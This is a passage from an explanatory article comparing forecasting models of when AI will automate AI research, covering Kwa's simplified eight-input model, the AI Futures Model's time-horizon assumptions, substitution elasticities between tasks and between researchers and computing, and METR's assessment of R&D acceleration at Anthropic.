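| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Researchers, L | doubling yearly until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold a year in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Under the range for 1/v, effective compute must rise 4.5-fold to 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa sampled each range from a triangular distribution, which makes values near the peak more likely than extreme ones. He called the ranges educated guesses, based on other timeline models and asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the project. In most runs, software is between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

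### What Kwa left out

The largest omission is the time horizon. Kwa starts instead from the share of research that AI already automates. He also drops research taste, which requires about another six inputs in the larger model.

In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100%, or full automation, at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa thought the 105% was somewhat arbitrary, and his curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it. He also assumed that automated tasks can't substitute at all for unautomated ones, whereas the AI Futures Model allows a little substitution.

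These choices were deliberately conservative, but Kwa noted that the way his model combines labour and computing is one simplification that makes arrival earlier. The model also assumes that once AI can do a task, that task never holds up the rest of the work, which looks optimistic too. In the larger model, AIs start only somewhat faster than human coders at a newly automated task and speed up over time.

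An earlier rebuild had a much larger effect on the date. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project had used a simpler model for *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. That model's median inputs gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than full coding automation. The AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

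- two years from a smaller boost to research before the milestone, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns;
- one year from slower projected growth in computing and staff;
- one year from treating computing for experiments as an input to research;
- one year from new estimates of various inputs, mostly for the time horizon.

Kwa kept diminishing returns, a slowdown in the growth of computing and staff, and computing as a research input. This probably explains much of why his forecast stayed close to the larger model's. He mostly removed detail about how coding and research taste improve, and about what happens after AI has taken over coding.

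### How far the dates are comparable

The two models forecast different milestones. The AI Futures Model's headline milestone is full coding automation by an AI called the Automated Coder, which may use 5% of a project's computing power. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. Kwa's model doesn't separate coding from taste, and he said his forecast applies to either milestone but not to the takeoff that follows.

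His 99% threshold probably falls after the Automated Coder. In the online discussion of his note, he treated 95% automation in his model as roughly equal to full coding automation in the larger one. The equations support this equivalence, because a curve that levels off at 105% reaches 100% when one that levels off at 100% reaches about 95%.

The arrival date depends heavily on the automation threshold. With every range at its midpoint, solving Kwa's equations step by step gives 99% automation in early 2033, close to his median. The same run reaches 95% in spring 2030 and 99.9% in about mid-2037. The 95% date is only a few months before the late 2030 date that the larger model gives with Eli Lifland's inputs.

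This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Kwa took some of his guesses from the same small group of models and forecasters, so a shared error would affect both dates. He would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### The inputs that matter in the small model

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, high values of β and 1/v delay the median date of 99% automation the most. Even with β at 0.9, the median is 2034. A high 1/v, which means slow automation, delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At that threshold, effective compute must rise 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Only about one run in ten has a 1/v that high if its triangular distribution peaks in the middle of its range.

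Kwa showed his results as graphs, so the dates in the next table come from the midpoint calculation, with one input changed at a time. That calculation matches his dates for both thresholds to within a year.

| Input | Date at the faster end | Date at the slower end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | end of 2028 | early 2038 | 9 years |
| Difficulty of software progress, β | early 2030 | mid-2035 | 5 years |
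| Share automated in January 2026 | early 2032 | early 2034 | 2 years |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | mid-2032 | mid-2033 | 1 year |
| Labour's share of returns | early 2033 | early 2033 | 2 or 3 months |

The speed of automation matters most because it sets the size of the gap in the basic equation. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes 3.3 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute when 1/v is 1.5, 6.3 when it is 2.85 and 9.3 when it is 4.2. Effective compute initially grows by 1.1 OOMs a year, and dividing by that rate gives waits of 3.0, 5.7 and 8.4 years. In the full calculation, the longest wait is about 12 years because growth slows after 2029.

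β affects the growth rate instead of the gap. All runs start with software improving fivefold a year. By the start of 2029, it is improving 27-fold a year if β is 0.3, about 4-fold at the midpoint and 2.5-fold if β is 1. The share of research already automated has a smaller effect. Moving it from 25% to 50% removes about 1.4 OOMs of the gap, which is worth little more than a year at the initial growth rate.

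Nobody has measured v directly. Kwa suggested estimating it by repeating studies of how much AI speeds up developers, by giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, or by counting how many tasks AI takes over each year. A commenter who experimented with the model also found that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power accounted for much of the result. Kwa agreed about the shape and asked for ideas for measuring it.

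Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. His results for the two most influential inputs don't quite support that. With the slowest automation in his range, 99% automation comes two years after that date even without a wall, although few of his runs combine such slow automation with average values for every other input.

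### The input that matters in the large model

The AI Futures Project ran its own sensitivity analysis, and its website gives the five most influential inputs the most prominent sliders. Kwa reported in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the arrival date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, how long a doubling now takes, and the time horizon required for the Automated Coder.

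The other inputs Kwa listed mainly affect the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The most important is how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Another is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, which has a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times the present speed. Although that range spans a factor of about 100, this input is not among the main influences on the date of coding automation. The model's creators spent little time on how a company would best divide its computing between training, experiments and running AIs, because they expected this to affect the results less than other choices.

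The input that Kwa criticised most is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". At 1, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and d is the factor, then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

when effective compute grows steadily. With d below 1, this total never exceeds D / (1 − d), however many doublings are needed. If D is 5.5 months and d is 0.9, the horizon reaches infinity after 55 months.

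In the December 2025 version, Daniel Kokotajlo required a time horizon of 3 years for the Automated Coder, and Lifland's median was 125 years. The next table starts from a horizon of one hour and counts 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Required horizon | Wait if d = 0.9 | Wait if d = 1 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 125 years | 3.9 years | 8.2 years | 4.3 years |

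Disagreement about the required horizon shifts the arrival date by two and a half years if doublings don't get easier, but hardly at all if they do. Dates in the full model shift much more. Kokotajlo's date moved by five years when he switched to a plain exponential, and the range that Kwa quoted spans 21 years. The shifts are larger partly because the model expects growth in computing and staff to slow. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this slowdown spreads the later part of the forecast over more years.

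The argument for d below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite on the most natural definition, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that this argument is only about how time horizons respond to effective compute, and doesn't change how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a coding team. One of the model's creators answered that a very long time horizon would itself be direct evidence that an AI could replace a coding team.

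The commenter's distinction seems right, but the input is still relevant. A model that uses a horizon threshold to find the compute requirement depends on an assumption about how the two are related. The 21-year range shows how little is known about that relation over horizons far longer than any METR has measured.

Kwa had raised a similar worry before he built his own model. He argued that a time horizon of several years is poorly defined because it isn't clear how much feedback the AI would get from a manager during the task. He also thought 3 years, let alone 125, was far more than AI would need to automate so much coding that experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too much, which was a large part of why he had set his own requirement lower.

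### When takeoff starts

Kwa also noticed that small changes to the doubling difficulty growth factor altered the length of takeoff. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was 2.7 years with the factor at 0.90 and more than four years at 1.00. This puzzled him because the project described the time horizon as affecting only the period before the Automated Coder.

One of the model's creators guessed that a later takeoff is slower because computing power is growing more slowly by then, and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in different ways:

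| Inputs changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Required horizon at its maximum, growth factor 0.95, doubling time 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Takeoff lasted about as long whichever input caused the delay, so these inputs seem to affect its length mainly by changing when it starts. The creator later added that a higher compute requirement for the Automated Coder could also affect takeoff by making the automation curve less steep, which changes how efficient the AIs are when takeoff begins. The slower growth of computing probably had the larger effect, but separating the two would have taken more work.

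### Lifland's objections

Lifland welcomed a model based on how much AI speeds up work, which forecasters call uplift, but he thought Kwa's gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. Another commenter warned that leaving out a poorly understood input can make a forecast look more precise without making it more accurate. Kwa answered that modellers shouldn't artificially widen a model's ranges to match their overall uncertainty, since the extra uncertainty may come from factors the model doesn't cover.

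They disagreed more about the evidence. Kwa claimed that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the date much more than time horizons could, and he used them to argue against the latest dates. If AI help was worth 1.6 times as many engineers at the start of 2026, his model implies 37.5% automation. If automation had been at most 20% a year earlier, it was rising fast enough to reach 95% by the time AI had a time horizon of 14 years. A 14-year horizon is well short of Lifland's 125 years and would put arrival before about 2045, even if doublings never got easier.

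Lifland doubted that anyone knew enough about current uplift, or about the shape of the automation curve, to draw this conclusion. He also corrected the uplift figure of 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the project's website, to 1.8. The correction helps Kwa's argument because it implies that automation rises faster, but it also shows how sensitive the estimate is to the uplift figure. Kwa assumed that effective compute grew 45-fold over the year. With an uplift of 1.6, this implies that 1/v is about 4.3, just above the top of his range. With 1.8, it is about 3.3. In the midpoint calculation, a difference of that size moves the date of 99% automation by roughly four years.

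Kwa conceded that better data were needed. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026, but they may have disagreed about how likely that was.

### Later versions

The AI Futures Project has since moved towards Kwa's approach, though its first revision, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), still relied on time horizons. In that update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These overall forecasts include adjustments for what the model leaves out. Both had shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from 3 years to 1. The sensitivity analysis had ranked both inputs near the top.

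The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It added two other ways to set the compute requirement, based on coding uplift and on the revenue of the leading AI company, and gave uplift the most weight. It also introduced an even smaller model with only three inputs. If u is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, the model assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

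wait = doubling time × log₂((required u − 1) / (present u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present speed-up, 20 for the requirement and 5 months for the doubling time, which give a wait of 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32, the value implied by the full model, adds less than four months. The choice of milestone therefore has little effect here, although it causes many problems with time horizons.

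The present speed-up matters more. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2, which is between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the average of 4 in an Anthropic staff survey. METR thought its own result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year to the wait, and starting from 1.04 adds nearly two years. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the survey suggests after a correction for an unusually capable model, the wait is six months shorter.

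The AI Futures Project found that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the three-input model before he set his own uplift inputs. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power.

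Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in this update, thought the model's forecasts were too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree after adopting the new methods. When a reader pointed out that their dates for AI matching top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks had not moved closer together, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

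## How far automated tasks can make up for unautomated ones

If AI can write any amount of code but can't choose which experiments to run, extra code soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution describes how far plentiful work on automated tasks can make up for scarce work on the others. Modellers disagree widely about its value. By one estimate, automating three quarters of research tasks speeds up research at most 8-fold, and by another at most 64-fold. But switching between these estimates seems to shift the arrival date by only one or two years, because most of the wait is over by the time AI can do three quarters of the tasks.

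### The task-based production function

Davidson adapted his treatment of automation from growth economics, which pictures production as a set of tasks that are all necessary. If qᵢ is the amount of task i that workers or machines complete, total output is

Y = (average of qᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets the elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Every value in this dispute is below zero, so unlimited output on some tasks still leaves total output finite. As a task's output qᵢ grows, qᵢ^ρ shrinks towards zero and the task drops out of the average, so the remaining tasks set the limit. If half the tasks become unlimited and the other half stay as they were, total output rises 4-fold at ρ = −0.5 but only 1.4-fold at ρ = −2.

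People also change what they work on. When AI automates a share x of the tasks, everyone who did them can move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI merely keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor:

minimum boost = 1 / (1 − x)

Davidson can treat this as a minimum because he counts a task as automated only if AI at least matches people's output on it. If AI's output is unlimited, the two effects multiply:

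maximum boost = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent is 3 at ρ = −0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = −2.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum, ρ = −2 | Maximum, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

The two maximums differ by a factor of 1.4 when AI does 20% of the work and by a factor of 32 when it does 90%.

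Real research would fall short of the maximum, and by more at ρ = −0.5. If AI does n times as much on each automated task as people do on each remaining one, the boost is

(1 / (1 − x)) × (1 − x + x × n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With half the tasks automated and n at 10, this comes to 4.6 at ρ = −0.5 and 2.8 at ρ = −2. At ρ = −2, ten times people's output is nearly as good as an unlimited amount.

Davidson applies the same formula to economic output and to the research done each year. He adds a limit, because neither people nor AI can do the tasks that require machines and equipment. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, he guessed that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and chip research about 100-fold. The largest figures in the table therefore can't occur in his full model unless the amount of equipment grows too.

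### Why the date moves so little

In Davidson's Monte Carlo, the median year in which AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks is 2038, and the median for 100% is 2043. He published the model in 2023, so about three quarters of the time to full automation passes before AI can automate 20% of tasks. The median for 20% of research tasks is slightly earlier, in late 2036. Until then, ρ = −2 and ρ = −0.5 give almost the same predicted rate of progress.

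There is also a limit to how much ρ can delay the date. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI's help shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5, so removing all of that help would lengthen takeoff by about seven years. Changing ρ would add less than that, because the minimum boost of 1/(1 − x) doesn't depend on ρ.

Davidson compares his simulation with a toy model that can show how much those seven years could change. In the toy model, the effective FLOP gap is a line from 1 to 0, and the position on the line, u, is the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Without AI's help, progress along the line has a constant speed of 1. With AI's help, the speed is 1/u, which is the minimum boost. The last 80% of the line then takes 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times faster, the same as in his full simulation.

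Replacing the minimum boost with the maximum boost for a given ρ makes the speed 1/u^k, where k = 1 − 1/ρ. The time needed for the last fraction f of the line is then

f^(k + 1) / (k + 1)

The next table scales the results so that going from 20% to 100% takes 12 years without AI's help:

| | 0% to 20% of tasks | 20% to 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3.0 years | 12.0 years | 15.0 years |
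| No substitution between tasks | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 7.5 years |
| ρ = −2 | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 6.0 years |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |

Raising ρ from −2 to −0.5 shortens takeoff by more than half but brings full automation forward by only a little over two years. Takeoff changes much more than the arrival date because most of the difference comes after AI can do 20% of the tasks.

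The toy model probably exaggerates the effect on both, because it assumes unlimited AI and lets research speed up every source of growth in effective compute, including spending. Davidson's full model uses ρ = −0.5 and still gives a takeoff of five years rather than 1.5, so diminishing returns and other bottlenecks must offset most of the extra speedup.

Davidson ranks ρ sixth among inputs by their effect on takeoff, but the ranking doesn't include arrival dates for different values of ρ. One critic of the model lowered ρ for research to −1.25, and full automation came later. But the critic also widened the effective FLOP gap to 7 OOMs and stopped developers from trading training compute for thinking time. Removing that trade alone adds about five years, so it's unclear from this run how much of the delay came from ρ.

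### A test in a smaller model

Kwa's eight-input model assumes no substitution between tasks, which makes it a convenient place to isolate the effect. His first equation contains the minimum boost, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of research that AI has automated. Raising this term to the power 1.5 or 3 turns it into the maximum boost for ρ = −2 or −0.5. With all his other inputs at their midpoints, the date of 99% automation changes as follows:

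| | Date if AI had automated 37.5% by January 2026 | Share automated if AI help was worth 1.6 times as many engineers | Date with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | early 2033 | 37.5% | early 2033 |
| ρ = −2 | autumn 2032 | 27% | late summer 2033 |
| ρ = −0.5 | autumn 2031 | 15% | end of 2033 |

If forecasters know the share of tasks that AI has automated, easier substitution brings the date forward by up to a year and a half. But nobody has measured that share directly. Kwa's range for it was an educated guess, and he suggested improving it by, among other things, asking lab employees how much AI helps them. If forecasters inferred the share from those answers, easier substitution would make the date later, because AI could give the same help by automating fewer tasks, which would leave more to automate.

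As with the parallelisation penalty, a forecaster who changes ρ without refitting the share of automated tasks will misjudge the size of the effect, and in this case even its direction. With or without refitting, changing ρ between −2 and −0.5 shifts the arrival date by about a year or less.

In his note for METR, Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplifications, one of which was removing substitution. The simplified model differs from the original in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of ρ, but his conclusion is consistent with the calculation.

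The elasticity could matter more if the last few tasks took a long time to automate. Suppose that people would need ten years to automate the last tenth of tasks without AI's help. If progress were proportional to research labour, the maximum boosts at 90% automation would reduce this to one year with no substitution, about four months at ρ = −2 and a few days at ρ = −0.5. The boosts at ρ = −2 and ρ = −0.5 differ by a factor of 32, but the waits differ by only about four months because even the smaller boost eliminates most of the ten years.

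In Kwa's model, however, progress at the midpoint rises only as about the 0.21 power of research labour, because computing power matters too. The ten years would then shrink to 4.8 years at ρ = −2 and 2.3 years at ρ = −0.5, a difference of 2.5 years. The difference is therefore large only if the final stretch is long and labour plays a limited role.

### Which value to use

Economists usually report σ rather than ρ, which hides how close some of the estimates are. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use σ = 0.3 in a model of the whole American economy. This is almost the same as the value for coding tasks in the AI Futures Model:

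| | σ | ρ | Maximum boost with half the tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.67 | −0.5 | 8 |
| AI Futures Model | 0.33 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.30 | −2.3 | 2.7 |
| Kwa | 0 | no finite value | 2 |

Jones and Tonetti based their choice on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A meta-analysis of these studies estimated a mean σ of 0.3, and two more recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond by changing which tasks they automate. Davidson's 0.67 is near the top of the highest range, so the evidence favours stronger bottlenecks than he assumed. But this evidence comes from the general economy, and research may be different. Davidson described his own evidence as only weakly relevant.

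Computers have become vastly more powerful since 2000, but their share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This also suggests an elasticity below 1, where an input's share shrinks as it becomes cheaper and more abundant. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

Davidson suggested that a forecaster who expects many new tasks that AI can't do could lower ρ to allow for them, and should also count them in the training requirement. But the requirement would then depend on how many new tasks people invent before AI catches up, which the model can't represent. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by keeping the set of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new ways of doing them, such as using a tractor to till soil.

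### Weak links in the economy

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. Jones and Tonetti illustrate them by asking how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some part of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and infinite productivity there would raise total output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% at σ = 0.3. For cognitive work worth a third of output, the gain would be about 18% at σ = 0.3.

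That 18% is the gain if the work on all other tasks stays the same. In Davidson's formula, the people whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks. If they could do all of those tasks, the gain would be nearly 80%. In this example, moving people matters more than the elasticity, which many critics of small estimates focus on.

The elasticity matters most when few tasks remain unautomated. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, and no workers move to the other 5%. Output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, but 400-fold at Davidson's value. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

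Historically, extending automation to more tasks seems to have mattered more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth in American business would have been at least 87% lower. The figure is still 57% at σ = 0.1. These estimates are rough because they had an AI model judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. Halving the measured rate of automation weakens the result considerably.

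In their forecast, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past trends. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060, but only after AI has automated the last weak links.

Critics think the forecast is too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, also expects AI to automate tasks much sooner than Jones considers. The dispute may therefore be partly about the pace of automation, not just the elasticity.

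A slow growth forecast also doesn't imply a late arrival date. Compute-based models estimate when AI will be able to do every cognitive task, while the economists forecast how output will change along the way. Weak links elsewhere in the economy delay AI's arrival only if they slow research or reduce the money available for computing. A shortage of kindergarten teachers, for example, would limit total output but hardly affect an AI lab.

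### Evidence from Anthropic

AI now does much of the coding at leading labs, so ρ may already have begun to matter. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

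METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration surprised METR's own team. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

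Outsiders can't check all of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to ρ.

The benchmarks may also miss the tasks that hold research back. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had little early data for it. It gave models five attempts at unusual machine learning problems, without outside tools. If AI is improving fastest at tasks that are easy to check, choosing research directions and judging unclear results could come to limit the pace of research.

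METR's figures give a rough idea of how much research AI has automated. If 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration comes from AI, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If tasks cannot substitute for one another and progress is proportional to research labour, this implies that AI has automated 42% of the work. The share could be as low as 30% at ρ = −2 and 17% at ρ = −0.5. These are shares of the work that remained in the earlier period, when AI was already helping.

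The implied automation shares are higher if a shortage of computing also holds research back. If progress rises only as the 0.55 power of research labour, AI's help must be equivalent to multiplying that labour by 2.7. This implies 63% automation with no substitution, at least 48% at ρ = −2 and at least 28% at ρ = −0.5. The true shares may be lower, because Anthropic has also given its researchers more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for this extra computing reduces AI's part of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

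When half of research is automated, changing ρ from −2 to −0.5 could almost triple the pace of research. ρ should therefore matter more to forecasters who expect full automation within a few years than it did to Davidson in 2023, at least as a share of the remaining wait. The effect in calendar time is still small, because a shorter wait leaves less time for the difference to build up.

### Estimating ρ from how researchers spend their time

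The amount of code engineers produce could help narrow the range. BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* reports Anthropic's finding that by May 2026, its AI system Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. A typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that half. If coding couldn't substitute for other work at all, the two would have to grow in proportion. Even with instant coding, engineers could at most double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore implies some substitution, if the extra code is as useful as the old.

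The production function also predicts how engineers would divide their time if they used it as productively as possible:

| | Increase in coding speed needed for 8 times as much code | Share of time spent coding | Overall gain in output per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −2 | 75-fold | 5% | 2.6-fold |
| ρ = −0.5 | 14-fold | 30% | 2.8-fold |

The overall gain is almost the same in both cases, so this measured total also barely depends on ρ, even though ρ greatly changes the explanation for it. A 75-fold increase in coding speed seems too high, which favours weaker bottlenecks than the economists assume. But AI may write longer code than people do, and engineers may ask for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. If only a quarter of the new output is as useful as the old code, the true increase is twofold, and even zero substitution would be possible.

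Time use would distinguish the two values of ρ better than lines of code would. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital. If Anthropic's engineers now spend about 30% of their time coding, the calculation would point to a ρ near −0.5, whereas 5% would point to −2.

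## How far researchers and computing power can replace each other

AI research needs ideas, which come from people or AIs, and computing power to test them. If more thinking can't make up for missing experiments, a large number of AI researchers may soon run short of computing power and add little. This possibility has little effect on the arrival date. In Kwa's eight-input model, changing labour's share of the returns to research moves the date of 99% automation by two or three months. Limiting substitution between labour and computing delays it by perhaps two years. But the same limit could determine whether software progress keeps accelerating after AI does all the research.

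### Two ways to combine labour and computing

Kwa's equations use the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With powers that add up to 1, it is

research effort = L^a × C^(1 − a)

where L is research labour and C is computing power. The labour share a, which equals α / (α + ζ) in Kwa's notation, is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Enough labour can always make up for scarce computing, but it may take a lot. With a at 0.25, doubling research effort through labour alone takes 16 times as many researchers.

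The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form allows for stronger bottlenecks:

research effort = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C are multiples of their present levels. Davidson used the same kind of formula for automated and unautomated tasks, but here ρ describes substitution between labour and computing. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity σ of 1. As ρ becomes very negative, research effort approaches min(L, C), so the scarcer input limits it. At any ρ below zero, unlimited labour alone can raise research effort only to (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times its present level.

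The AI Futures Model has a separate ρ for each kind of bottleneck. Its median is −2 between coding tasks but only −0.15 between labour and computing, with a plausible range that includes zero. According to Kwa's note for METR, Lifland rejected Cobb-Douglas because it implies that infinite computing power would bring infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa found this less absurd because he thought developers with infinite computing power would need only days or weeks to build superintelligence, which might then take months to find algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years.

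### The labour share

Kwa's range for the labour share was 0.12 to 0.35. He explained that this input doesn't matter as much as one might expect because labour and computing are both growing quickly, labour through automation and computing through investment.

The growth rates in his model show how this works. With the other inputs at their midpoints, labour per remaining task initially grows by about 0.45 OOMs a year and computing power by 0.41. Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares:

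0.12 × 0.45 + 0.88 × 0.41 = 0.415 OOMs a year

0.35 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.41 = 0.424 OOMs a year

The gap between the two results is the change in the labour share (0.23) times the difference between the growth rates (0.04). Nearly tripling the labour share speeds up the growth of research effort by only about 2%.

Estimates for real companies also show research staff and computing for experiments growing at similar rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts both at roughly threefold a year, in which case the weights make no difference. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used less equal rates, equivalent to 2.3-fold a year for labour and 3.7-fold for computing. Raising the labour share from 0.12 to 0.35 still only lowers the growth of research effort from 3.5-fold to 3.1-fold a year.

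Kwa's range may be too low. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its share of the returns. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI research, cites a news report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Those figures imply a labour share of 41%. In ordinary research and development the share is about 70%, according to American data quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Even a 70% share would bring 99% automation forward by only about six months in the midpoint calculation.

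The labour share becomes important if one of the two inputs stops growing. If computing power stopped growing, research effort would initially grow by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year with a labour share of 0.12, and by 0.16 with a labour share of 0.35.

### Adding bottlenecks to the small model

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, tested a stronger version of the objection in a comment on Kwa's post. He replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function of labour and computing, and gave min(L, C) as the most extreme case. This changed the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, not the elasticity between tasks, which Kwa had already set to zero.

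He expected this parameter to be crucial and said economists generally agree that it is. To his surprise, it made little difference, "perhaps pushing things out two years". He offered this as a rough finding and did not give his settings.

The midpoint calculation suggests where such a delay might come from. The next table replaces Cobb-Douglas with min(L, C), assuming that the two inputs are in balance in January 2026 and that software still starts out improving fivefold a year:

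| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 99% automation with Cobb-Douglas | With no substitution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | end of 2028 | spring 2029 | 4 months |
| 2.85 | early 2033 | spring 2033 | 3 months |
| 4.2 | early 2038 | late 2039 | 19 months |

With fast or average automation, computing power is the scarcer input, but it grows quickly enough to keep the delay short. With slow automation, labour is scarcer for most of the run, because hiring slows much more after 2029 than computing growth does. The longest delay therefore comes from a shortage of researchers, although people usually worry about a shortage of computing power.

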